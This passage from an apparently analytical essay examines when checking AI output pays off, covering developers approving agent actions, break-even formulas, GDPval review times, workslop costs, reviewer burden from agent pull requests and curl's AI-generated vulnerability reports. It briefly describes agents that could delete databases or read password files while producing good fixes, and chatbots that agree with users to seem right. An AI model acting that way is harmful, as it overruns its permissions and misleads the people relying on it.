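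The survey also covered checking that developers do while an agent is working. The agent may ask permission to run a command, open a file or connect to an outside service, and the developer has to decide on the spot. Code review can miss a mistake made at this stage because it may never appear in the finished code. For instance, an agent could delete a customer database or read a file of passwords and still submit a good bug fix.

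Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a manager can't assume that someone who reads code carefully also supervises the agent carefully. However, developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, such as destructive commands, without looking closely.

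Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

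The survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits and left out anyone who had given up on agents. The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly, and may have thrown out some honest answers. Approving an action without a close look isn't always careless, since many requests are routine.

Approving code without understanding it is harder to defend. Half of the respondents said they sometimes did this because rewriting the code would take too long. Respondents who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say so. Many developers save time with agents by working this way.

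## When checking pays for the user, and how much people check

Developers who approve code they don't understand are taking a risk to save time, and sometimes that is sensible. Checking takes time on every answer but helps only when the answer is wrong, so a user who checks everything can spend more time checking than she would have lost to the errors.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose an office manager has to compare quotes from three suppliers and recommend one. She can do the job by hand or give it to an AI assistant. Her decision depends on seven numbers:

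- T, the time the job takes by hand (60 minutes)
- m, the time she spends writing the request and waiting (5 minutes)
- c, the time a check takes (15 minutes)
- p, the chance that the output is right (0.9)
- d, the chance that her check catches an error if there is one
- L, the loss if an error gets through, converted into minutes of her work
- s, the share of that loss that she bears herself

If her check catches every error, she spends m + c minutes on each job, plus another T minutes whenever the output is wrong and she has to do the work by hand. Her average time is m + c + (1 − p)T, which is less than T when

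p > (m + c) ÷ T

With her numbers, the assistant saves time if it is right in more than a third of cases. A tool that is usually wrong can therefore be worth trying, as long as she can check its output quickly and reliably.

At p = 0.9, the job takes her 26 minutes on average: 5 for the request, 15 for the check, and 6 for redoing one job in ten. That is 2.3 times as fast as doing it by hand, which takes an hour. Counting only the five-minute request would put the gain at 12-fold. A more accurate assistant wouldn't raise the actual gain much, because even if the output were always right, the job would take 20 minutes for as long as she kept checking.

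She could also skip the check. Her average cost is then m + (1 − p)sL. If she does check, it is m + c + (1 − p)[dT + (1 − d)sL], because she redoes the errors she catches and pays her share of the loss on the rest. Checking is cheaper when

c < (1 − p) × d × (sL − T)

The right-hand side is the average benefit of a check. She benefits only if there is an error and she catches it. She then avoids her share of the loss but spends an hour doing the job by hand.

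Suppose the check catches 80% of errors and she bears the whole loss. Checking pays once an error would cost her more than about 248 minutes, or $124 if her time is worth $30 an hour. Changing one number at a time moves that threshold:

| Situation | Checking pays if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|
| She bears the whole loss and knows that the assistant is right 90% of the time | 248 minutes |
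| The check takes 5 minutes instead of 15 | 123 minutes |
| She bears only half of the loss | 495 minutes |
| She believes that the assistant is right 97% of the time | 685 minutes |

The threshold doubles when the user bears only half of the loss, because she considers only her own share when deciding whether to check. Her employer might bear the other half.

In the last row, the assistant agrees with her hunch about the best supplier. This may make her more confident without making the answer any more accurate, as happened to people in the number puzzle. She then expects to find 3 errors in 100 jobs instead of 10, so for any loss between 248 and 685 minutes, she skips a check that she should have made.

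These results assume that a right answer never fails the check. If one in twenty did, she would redo some good work and the threshold would rise from 248 minutes to 281. They also assume that she redoes a wrong answer from scratch. If she could repair it in ten minutes, the threshold would fall to 198. A third assumption is that she cares only about average losses, although someone who couldn't tolerate one large loss would have a lower threshold. The calculation also leaves out what she learns about p from checking, which may make an occasional check worthwhile even when it takes more time than it saves.

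If an uncaught error would lose her more than about 1,760 minutes (29 hours), she should do the job by hand. Her check misses a fifth of the assistant's errors, so 2% of jobs still go wrong, and above that limit the expected loss is greater than the time the assistant saves. This assumes that she makes no mistakes when working by hand. If she made an equally damaging mistake in 1% of those jobs, the limit would rise to about 3,260 minutes.

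### Sensible shortcuts and overreliance

Accepting a wrong answer isn't always overreliance. If the manager would lose 100 minutes to an error, she is right to skip the check, even though one answer in ten will be wrong. She spends an average of 15 minutes if she doesn't check and about 27 if she does. An experiment that counts how many wrong answers people accept would count her sensible choice as a failure. This matters most when participants have little to lose, as in the number puzzle.

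Now suppose an error would waste 400 minutes. If all of that time is hers and she knows how accurate the assistant is, she checks, because checking cuts her average loss from 45 minutes to about 33. If she wrongly believes the assistant is right 97% of the time, she skips the check, expecting to save 7 minutes, and instead loses 12 on average. This is overreliance, and better information about the assistant's accuracy would help her.

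If she knows the true accuracy but bears only half of the loss, she also skips the check. This saves her about 4 minutes on average, while other people lose 16 minutes. She has judged her own interests correctly, so telling her that the assistant is often wrong won't change her mind. She would check if she bore more of the loss or if checking took less time. Whether she should have checked, and so whether this is overreliance, depends on whether we count other people's losses.

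A record of her behavior would look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to know what she believed about the assistant and who would have suffered the consequences of the error. Studies of checking seldom record either.

### Review time in OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI has made a similar calculation with estimates from real work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their own work. For the 220 tasks in the public set, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version.

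If someone tries the model once, reviews the result and does the job by hand when it isn't good enough, the average time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's time, R is the review time and H is the time to do the task by hand. The win rate w is how often expert graders preferred the model's work to a human professional's. This is the manager's first formula with different letters, and it also assumes that reviewers catch every error.

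The 2025 results show how much of the apparent gain goes into review and rework. A figure below 1 means using the model took longer than doing the job by hand.

| Model | Win rate | Speed gain, ignoring review and rework | Try once, then do it by hand | Keep trying until the result is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
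| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task. Adding 109 minutes for review and an average of 246 for rework gives 360 minutes, a saving of 44. A model needs a win rate of about 28% to break even, so using GPT-4o lost time and using o4-mini saved almost none. The savings in money were slightly larger, at 1.18 times for one try with GPT-5 and 1.63 times for repeated tries.

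With GPT-4o, someone who kept trying would review eight versions on average before getting a good one, so persistence made matters worse. Patwardhan and colleagues think their method underestimates the models here, because people would improve their requests and review faster after the first attempt. But it could also overestimate them, because if a model fails some tasks every time, repeated tries add reviews without producing a usable result.

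The results also depend on the standard the work has to meet. The formula assumes that people redo a model's work unless graders prefer it to an expert's, so even a tie leads to seven hours of rework. When other experts looked at a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the human version. Only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If people redid only the work rated that way, they would redo at most about 18% of tasks and would be more than twice as fast with GPT-5 as without it. A client who pays for an expert's best work might still object to the weaker work that was left as it was.

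About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be dangerously wrong or harmful, such as a wrong diagnosis. The time estimates don't account for the consequences of such mistakes. They also leave out the time usually spent reviewing human work, and this omission makes AI look worse than it should in the comparison.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In Patwardhan and colleagues' updated *GDPval* results from 2026, the top model reached roughly 74%. If reviewers accepted ties and still took 109 minutes, this improvement would raise the speedup from about 1.25 times to a little under 1.9 times. Even a model that always won couldn't make people more than 3.7 times as fast unless review also became quicker.

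### Paying a company to check

The office manager might prefer to buy answers that someone else has already checked. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, built a theoretical model of a market in which companies buy answers from AI providers, check them and resell them. They call these companies "AI agents", but "resellers" avoids confusion with coding agents.

Some users, such as lawyers and doctors, have a lot at stake, while others use the service for entertainment. In the numerical example, a right answer is worth 3 to a high-stakes user and a wrong one is worth −10. For a low-stakes user, the values are 1 and −1.5. Everyone gets the same service at the same price.

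Users can see the price and which AI model the reseller uses, but not how much it checks. More checking reduces wrong answers according to

rate of wrong answers = h₀ × exp(−β × effort)

Here h₀ is the AI model's error rate without checking, and β measures how well checking works. In the example β is 0.7, so each unit of effort roughly halves the number of wrong answers. The cost of effort is effort squared divided by eight, so each additional unit adds more cost than the one before.

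A reseller could charge for checking and not do it. What stops it is that a user who gets a wrong answer leaves for good. Checking is worthwhile for the reseller only if

cost of checking ≤ δ × (reduction in the rate of wrong answers) × (future profit from the customer)

where δ is how much the reseller values money in the next period compared with money now. If it doesn't care about the future, δ is zero and it does no checking. It also has no reason to check if it makes no profit on the customer, because losing one would then cost it nothing. Competition therefore can't push the price all the way down to cost.

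Users pay for the reseller's checking through the price. In the example, checking effort levels off at about 1.97. At that level, with the cheaper of two AI models, the formulas give a price of about 0.87, made up of 0.05 for the answer, 0.49 for checking and 0.33 in profit, which gives the reseller a reason to check. Low-stakes users gain almost nothing at that price, so a reseller that checked more and charged for it would lose them. High-stakes users might gladly pay for more checking, but they share the service with low-stakes users who wouldn't.

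Iyidogan and Ozkes write that wrong answers fall below 2% at this level of effort, but the values they give for the cheaper model produce a wrong-answer rate of 5%.

The main result is that resellers check more, and charge more, as the share of high-stakes users grows. That share also affects which AI model resellers buy. Before checking, the cheaper model is wrong 20% of the time and costs 0.05 per answer, while the more expensive one is wrong 13% of the time and costs 0.30. If fewer than about 26% of users are high-stakes, resellers do best with the cheaper model and extra checking. Above that, they do better with the more accurate model.

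The weakest assumption is that users notice every wrong answer. In the experiments on agreeable chatbots, people often missed errors and became more confident. If customers notice only one error in four, a reseller that skips checking loses a quarter as many customers as it would if they noticed every error, so it has much less reason to check. It might even keep more customers by agreeing with them. Concern for reputation should give resellers more reason to check where mistakes soon become obvious, as when a program crashes, than where a plausible wrong answer may go unnoticed for years.

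### What people say they do

Surveys suggest that most users check at least some of the time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Among those who used AI chatbots, 38% said they always checked the output, 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they never did.

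A quarter described checking more when a mistake would matter more, which fits the break-even calculation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". Another was more likely to check if an error would do more harm, if the answer seemed illogical, or if they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge. Some people also relied on intuition, which takes almost no effort but is a poor way to catch a plausible error.

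The 38% is probably too high, because some people who said they always checked also admitted to accepting AI summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, since someone who checks only important answers also relies on unchecked ones.

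Oyemike and colleagues found even more reported checking in Kenya and Nigeria, where 84.6% of 411 users said they compared AI answers with an outside source, most commonly Google (64.5%). They use "alignment debt" for the extra work people have to do when an AI system doesn't suit their circumstances, and they looked at four kinds of problem. Of the 385 people they could classify, 51.9% had trouble with language or culture, such as a system that misunderstood their accent. Slow or weak connections affected 43.1%, wrong or unsupported answers 33.8%, and difficulty writing prompts 14.0%.

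Of the people who complained of wrong or unsupported answers, 91.5% checked, compared with 80.8% of the others. They may check because they expect more errors, but people who check more also find more errors to complain about. People with poor connections were slightly less likely to check (80.7% compared with 87.2%). That difference could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if a poor connection raises c. Such users may then spend less time checking and lose more from the assistant's errors.

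People with more kinds of problems also consulted more sources. The average rose from 1.48 sources for those with one kind to 3.50 for those with all four, although only six people had all four. The sample was young and well educated, and 79% used AI every day. Oyemike and colleagues expect the burden to be heavier for people with less education or worse internet access.

Students also report a lot of checking when they work alone. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), no more than 8% of those who used AI on any assignment said they did no checking. The most common method was thinking the answer through, which works only if the student knows enough to spot a mistake.

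Teamwork may make people check less. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) reports that 12.2% of students did no checking on individual assignments, compared with 32.6% on team assignments. In a team, each student bears only part of the loss from an error and can hope that someone else will check. But the assignments may have differed in other ways. On the first team project, 61.4% did no checking, and that share fell on later projects, so unfamiliarity may also explain some of the difference.

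Some people avoid checking by using AI less. In the interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), users said they assumed an answer was wrong until they had checked it. Twenty-two of them had stopped using AI for particular tasks but kept it for others. A study of checking would miss this response, because people who do a task without AI have no AI output to check.

### What chat records show

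Records of conversations show much less checking than surveys do. In *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Users visibly checked facts in 8.7% of them and questioned the reasoning in 15.8%. They checked facts in only 5.5% of conversations where Claude produced something like a document or an app, compared with 9.2% of the others. This may be because polished work looks as if it doesn't need checking, but users may also have checked it outside the recorded conversation, for example by testing the app or showing the document to a colleague.

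In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined how users responded to answers that contained something to check. They used a larger set of conversations from 2023 to 2025, mostly with ChatGPT and three other assistants. In 28.7% of 368,644 cases, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

That figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's because it counts single replies instead of whole conversations and includes disputes as well as checks. Neither study recorded whether a user opened another website, and Biswas and Lin counted "Are you sure?" as a check, though it is a weak one. So the true share of answers that people properly checked could be higher or lower than 28.7%.

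Checking was concentrated in some conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the top tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. Conversations about technical help were more than twice as likely to be in that group as those about writing. This may be because users notice a program that doesn't run more easily than a weak paragraph.

The answers seldom made checking easy. Only 1.33% included a web address, though some links may have been lost when people exported their conversations. By contrast, 31.9% used language that appealed to research, experts or some other authority. That figure is too high, because a manual check of a small sample suggested that about a third of the matches were mistaken. Even so, answers often mentioned support that users would have had to find themselves.

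### Making checks cheaper or better

A source that the user can open reduces the effort of checking (c), but a general warning doesn't. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to systems such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's help tool. It separates skepticism (realizing that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies it summarizes looked at reliance, but only six looked at verification and two at skepticism. If people in a study stop following bad advice, we often can't tell whether they checked it or just became less willing to follow any advice.

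In the studies reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they made an answer feel complete. General warnings had little effect. In one trial, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how often medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

The break-even calculation suggests why. A general warning may lower the manager's estimate of p, but it applies equally to every answer, so she can't use it to decide which ones to check. If she already knew that the assistant was right 90% of the time, she learns nothing new from it. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, helping people find errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues caution that the evidence for such targeted advice is still limited. They also found no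 study that compared how much people check answers on high-risk and low-risk topics.

Sometimes people have the time to check but don't know enough to do it well. For *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, Anthropic interviewed 129 people who had signed up for its AI courses. About half described comparing Claude's work with something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person. Lack of expertise in the subject was the most common obstacle among the 62 people who named one, though Anthropic had expected it to be lack of time. The interviewees were mostly experienced users who wanted to get better at working with AI, so they may have been more willing than most to spend time on checking.

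For someone without expertise, d is low. If the office manager could catch only one error in five, a 15-minute check would be worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 810 minutes. She may be right to skip it, even though the assistant's errors are just as frequent and just as harmful. Asking a colleague who knows the suppliers might be a much better check, but it would also take the colleague's time.

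## Costs passed to colleagues, code reviewers and maintainers

If the office manager asks a colleague to check the assistant's supplier comparison, he at least knows what she wants from him. But many people pass on AI-written work without checking it or saying that they haven't, and the recipient finds out only by reading closely. Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do or redo the substance. Their article, quoted in Willison (2025), describes the effort as moving "from creator to receiver".

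In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described colleagues leaving them to verify claims, read through padding or redo work they could have given to an AI themselves. One complained about colleagues who forward a polished draft without warning that nobody has checked the details. Another was angry at colleagues who do give one, because a note saying "please verify for accuracy" felt like "subcontracting the work to ME!" A warning makes recipients less likely to rely on a mistake, but they still have to check the draft.

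Fahn and Li, writing for the University of Hong Kong's Centre for AI, Management and Organization, explain why recipients can't easily tell what needs checking. A long, coherent, well-written report used to be imperfect evidence that its author had put some thought into it, but an assistant can now produce one in minutes, whether or not its claims are true. Rough writing isn't a reliable sign of human work either. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes workers who put considerable effort into removing telltale AI phrasing and adding deliberate errors to make the text look human-written, without checking whether it is right.

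### Why senders and reviewers skip the check

The sender can often check AI-written work faster than the recipient. Suppose an analyst uses AI to write a sales report in 20 minutes instead of two hours. Checking the figures would take her 30 minutes, because she knows which spreadsheets they came from, but it would take her manager 70. The company saves 70 minutes of staff time if she does the check, but only 30 if she leaves it to him, compared with a handwritten report that needed no check.

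She has a reason to leave the checking to him. Fahn and Li argue that employers judge people mainly on visible output, such as documents and slides, while checking is slow and mostly invisible. Faster production makes skipping the check more tempting. Skipping the half-hour check now cuts her total time by 60%, whereas it would have cut it by 20% when the report took two hours to write.

*The Verification Shift* (2026), which Fahn wrote with Jie Gong for the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, argues that reviewers will tend to rubber-stamp work when their employer rewards speed. Reviewers who face no consequences for missed errors will be less attentive, much like users who bear only part of a loss.

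Adding an AI reviewer may make people even less careful. Fahn and Li cite evidence that people scrutinize work less once an algorithm has checked it. Consistent with this, written comments from human reviewers became much rarer as AI review spread at the software company He and colleagues studied. But those reviewers also had twice as many changes to review, which could explain the drop without any change in their trust.

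Fahn and Li recommend promoting people for catching subtle errors, and agreeing on specifications and tests before anyone generates the work so that some of the checking happens earlier. Fahn and Gong add that reviewers should answer for errors that later cause rework or complaints. These recommendations rest on economic reasoning, and neither piece tests them. Paying people to find errors can also backfire, as the curl project found with its security reports.

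### Recalculating the $9 million estimate

BetterUp and Stanford surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* reports that the researchers defined workslop for respondents without using the name. About 40% had received some in the past month, and they said they spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each instance. The researchers used respondents' salaries to estimate a cost of $186 a month, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees.

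BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* calls the $186 a monthly cost per employee. If that meant every employee, the company would lose $22.3 million a year. The $9 million figure works only if the $186 applies to the people who receive workslop:

10,000 employees × 40% × $186 × 12 months = $8.9 million

ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* puts the share at 41%, which brings the total to $9.15 million. That averages about $76 a month per employee across the whole workforce.

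Most of this cost would exist without AI. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp researcher, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that people spent about 20 minutes more on each instance than if the sender hadn't used AI. By that estimate, they would have spent the other 96 minutes on the colleague's work anyway. The extra cost is 20/116 of the headline figure, or about $32 a month for each recipient and $1.6 million a year for the company.

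That calculation assumes that AI didn't increase the amount of work people sent. If a document would never have existed without AI, all 116 minutes are extra. If that is true of a quarter of the documents, the average extra time rises to 44 minutes and the company's annual cost rises to about $3.5 million. None of these totals subtracts the time senders saved.

All the times are people's own estimates. The 20-minute comparison is especially uncertain because it requires people to imagine doing the same work without AI, and the programmers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about a similar question. Recipients may also have blamed AI for ordinary bad work, and Axios points out that employees wrote poor memos long before AI. BetterUp has a commercial interest in the result. It presents the survey beside a pitch for its own platform, and its chief executive, Alexi Robichaux, co-wrote the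 follow-up article, *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026).

A fuller research paper, *Workslop*, reports on a representative survey of 962 full-time US desk workers. Of these, 38% had received workslop, and they spent about 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. That is roughly 2% of a full-time worker's hours, or less than 1% averaged over everyone surveyed. These hours are also self-reported, but they suggest that workslop is a real but fairly modest nuisance.

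Many recipients also send workslop. In the fuller paper, 52.7% of workers said they had sent some. Niederhoffer and colleagues give almost the same figure, although Axios had earlier reported 18% among people who use AI at work. The gap may come from the wording, since the higher figure includes anyone who said that even some of the AI-generated work they sent was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. One in ten said this of at least half the AI-generated work they sent.

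Niederhoffer and colleagues mainly blame overwork and vague orders to use AI. Sending workslop was more common among people whose employers encouraged AI use, who had little control over how they used it, or who trusted it highly. These are correlations, so they can't show that changing a company's policy would solve the problem. *AI Workslop* (2026) points out that a bad document doesn't prove its sender was lazy. The sender may have spent an hour on it but lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong.

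### More reviewing for the most experienced developers

Software projects record who wrote and who reviewed each change, so researchers can measure the two groups separately. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studies the first preview of GitHub Copilot, in June 2021, which officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The study compares Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with projects in seven others, such as Java and C, over a year before the preview and a year after it. It covers 2,755 projects and, in a separate analysis of individuals, 1,699 contributors.

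Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more new lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests, relative to projects in other languages. For a given number of pull requests, developers also made 2.4% more revisions after submitting them. The least active quarter of contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter, whom the researchers call core contributors, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits (saved sets of changes).

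The increase in reviewing was small. A core contributor had been reviewing about 166 pull requests a year, so 6.5% is roughly ten more. Xu and colleagues connect this with a loss of 164 commits a year, about two months' worth for these developers. Ten reviews can hardly take two months, so something else probably explains most of the drop. The evidence that core contributors' reviewing rose more than other people's is also weak (significant only at the 10% level), and the researchers couldn't see which individuals used Copilot. Their result is reasonable evidence that an early autocomplete tool shifted some work to experienced developers, but a poor guide to how much work agents shift now.

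Three of the same researchers have since studied a tool meant to relieve reviewers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests before a person decides whether to accept them. Pull requests from people were merged faster, which helped the contributors and anyone waiting for the change. But the projects also received more pull requests, and the workload rose for their maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide what goes into it.

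A reviewing tool can save time on every change and still increase total review time. If it makes each review 10% shorter but attracts 20% more submissions, total review time rises by 8%. The number of submissions from people later fell, but the increase in submissions from bots lasted, and the bots' submissions took longer to merge. Most of these bots follow fixed rules for routine jobs, so the findings may not apply to coding agents.

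### Pull requests written by agents

Many changes from coding agents enter projects with little visible review. Of the 6,819 accepted agent pull requests in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), only 1,501 (22%) had review comments, counting those from bots. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to fix slow or wasteful code. Projects took a median of 1.2 hours to merge a change and 24.3 hours to reject one. Of the 480 rejected changes, 37% were closed within a day without a written comment from a person.

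These times include waiting, so they don't measure reviewers' labor. Some rejections weren't human decisions, because the agent Devin closes its own pull requests after a period of inactivity.

Reviewers who do engage with AI-written code seem to need more exchanges. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. So a low average review time could hide both changes that get too little attention and changes that take up a disproportionate amount of it.

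Reviewers also divide their time differently when a change is AI-written. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time each takes, from 1 (most) to 8 (least). Understanding a change from its description had an average rank of 2.98 for human-written changes and 4.01 for AI-written ones. Writing feedback also ranked lower for AI-written changes, at 6.06 compared with 5.25. Perhaps reviewers give less weight to a description that an agent may have written, and see less point in explaining a mistake to someone who will paste the explanation into an agent. The rankings can't show whether the whole review takes longer.

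Projects could protect their reviewers more easily if they could tell in advance which submissions will take the most work to review. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to predict this using only information available when a pull request opens, such as its size and description. Their models predicted quite accurately whether a project would accept a pull request. They were much worse at predicting the number of comments or the time to merge, which probably depend heavily on who is available and how each project works. A maintainer could therefore use such a model to find changes that are likely to be accepted, but not to reliably estimate how much work they will take.

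In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), agent pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the rest. Among changes to the same project, however, those with more review activity were more likely to need a later fix. Difficult changes probably attract both more discussion and more bugs, so these figures can't show how many repairs a longer review would have prevented.

At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers didn't seem to submit extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But even if AI-written changes are no less reliable, a team that produces more changes has more to repair. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reversals.

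Some of the burden falls on newcomers who want to contribute. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected. If maintainers grow wary of strangers because some submit unchecked AI output, careful newcomers have to do more to earn their trust.

Projects have started to make contributors responsible for the checking. Research cited in the same paper found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub had a policy on AI contributions. Most of these policies allowed AI, but 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose its use. The 239 reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also accepted AI-written changes in principle, but they wanted a contributor who could explain the change, show that it worked,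 answer questions and take responsibility for it afterwards.

### Security reports at curl

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) compares reviewers' time to a shared pasture. Each contributor gains from submitting more, but all of them draw on the same limited supply of attention. The paper's opening example is curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, which a small team maintains. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimates that it has thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions.

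Curl used to pay people who reported genuine security flaws. AI made it easy to write a plausible report about a flaw that didn't exist, and the team had to investigate each one. According to LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts, and he tried public shaming, which helped a little. The project stopped the payments at the end of January 2026.

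Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of December 13, 2025 describes a week in which the team received six reports, two of them obvious slop. But AI tools had found all three confirmed vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

Ending the payments reduced the number of reports only briefly. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Their quality was higher than ever. In a later post, collected with *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. Curl is therefore no longer a good example of a project receiving slop, but its maintainers have more work than before.

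A true report can take much longer to handle than a false one. The team has to confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code, and publish an explanation. In May this took up almost all of Stenberg's days. He normally works about 50 hours a week but was working more than ever, and his wife told him for the first time she was worried about his hours.

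AI-assisted reports also often run to hundreds of lines and tend to treat ordinary bugs as security flaws. Stenberg's figures for four batches, including the week covered in *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026, show how much sorting maintainers still have to do. Mythos is an Anthropic model, and OSS-Scanner is Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects.

| Batch | Claimed vulnerabilities | What the curl team concluded |
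|---|---|---|
| One week in December 2025 | 6 | At least one real vulnerability, two obvious slop |
| One week in April 2026 | 7 | One real vulnerability |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | One real vulnerability, one ordinary bug, three false alarms |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | Five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, four with nothing to fix |

The team spent several hours reducing the five Mythos findings to one. The OSS-Scanner results were more useful, since 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing, but all five vulnerabilities had low severity. Some of the suggested fixes were almost right, though more often people had to write their own. One report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Anthropic paid to run the scan, but the maintainers sorted the results and made most of the repairs.

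People who use curl have benefited from all this work. AI scanning tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months up to May. By November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced an early release in October to fix 22 of them, including the first since 2023 that the project rated high severity. AI tools also comment on proposed changes to curl, and he thinks the code would be worse without them.

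A few people maintain curl, which runs on billions of devices. In July 2026 the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg says the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation, work that the reports had crowded out. He had promised that paying customers would still get support during the break. This gave companies that depended on curl without paying a reason to buy a support contract, but none did.

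Since October 26, the project has asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work needed for each report, only to spread it among more people. Public reporting also gives attackers a little longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, so users now face more risk because the maintainers can't keep up with the work.

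## How contracts, professional rules and courts assign the duty to check

Most people who use an AI assistant have accepted vendor terms that make them responsible for checking its output. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, include the sentence "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". In Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users agree that they should not rely on Claude's answers or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". OpenAI's *Business terms* also make companies "solely responsible" for evaluating output.

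The same vendors advertise how capable their models are. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, promising expert-level intelligence for everyone, and Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.5 that November as the best model in the world for coding and agents. The advertising and the terms could both be accurate, because a very good assistant still makes mistakes. But people often consult an expert because they can't judge the answer themselves.

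OpenAI and Anthropic both limit what they will pay a user who loses money by relying on a wrong answer. OpenAI's limit is $100 or whatever the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic counts only the previous six months. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. The office manager's time is worth $30 an hour, so a bad supplier comparison that wasted 29 hours would cost her about $870. She might recover nothing, because both companies also exclude many kinds of loss and supply their services "as is".

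OpenAI does accept one risk from its output. Under its *Service terms* (2026), it covers customers who build its models into their own products against claims that the output infringes intellectual property, with some exceptions. OpenAI may find this easier to promise than cover for wrong answers because it chose the training data, while the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the customer does with it.

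### People who never accepted the terms

A disclaimer can decide whether the vendor or the user bears a loss, as far as the law allows, but it can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it. For example, an online shop's customers can demand their money back from the shop, whatever the shop agreed with its AI vendor. The shop may be unable to recover more than a token amount from the vendor.

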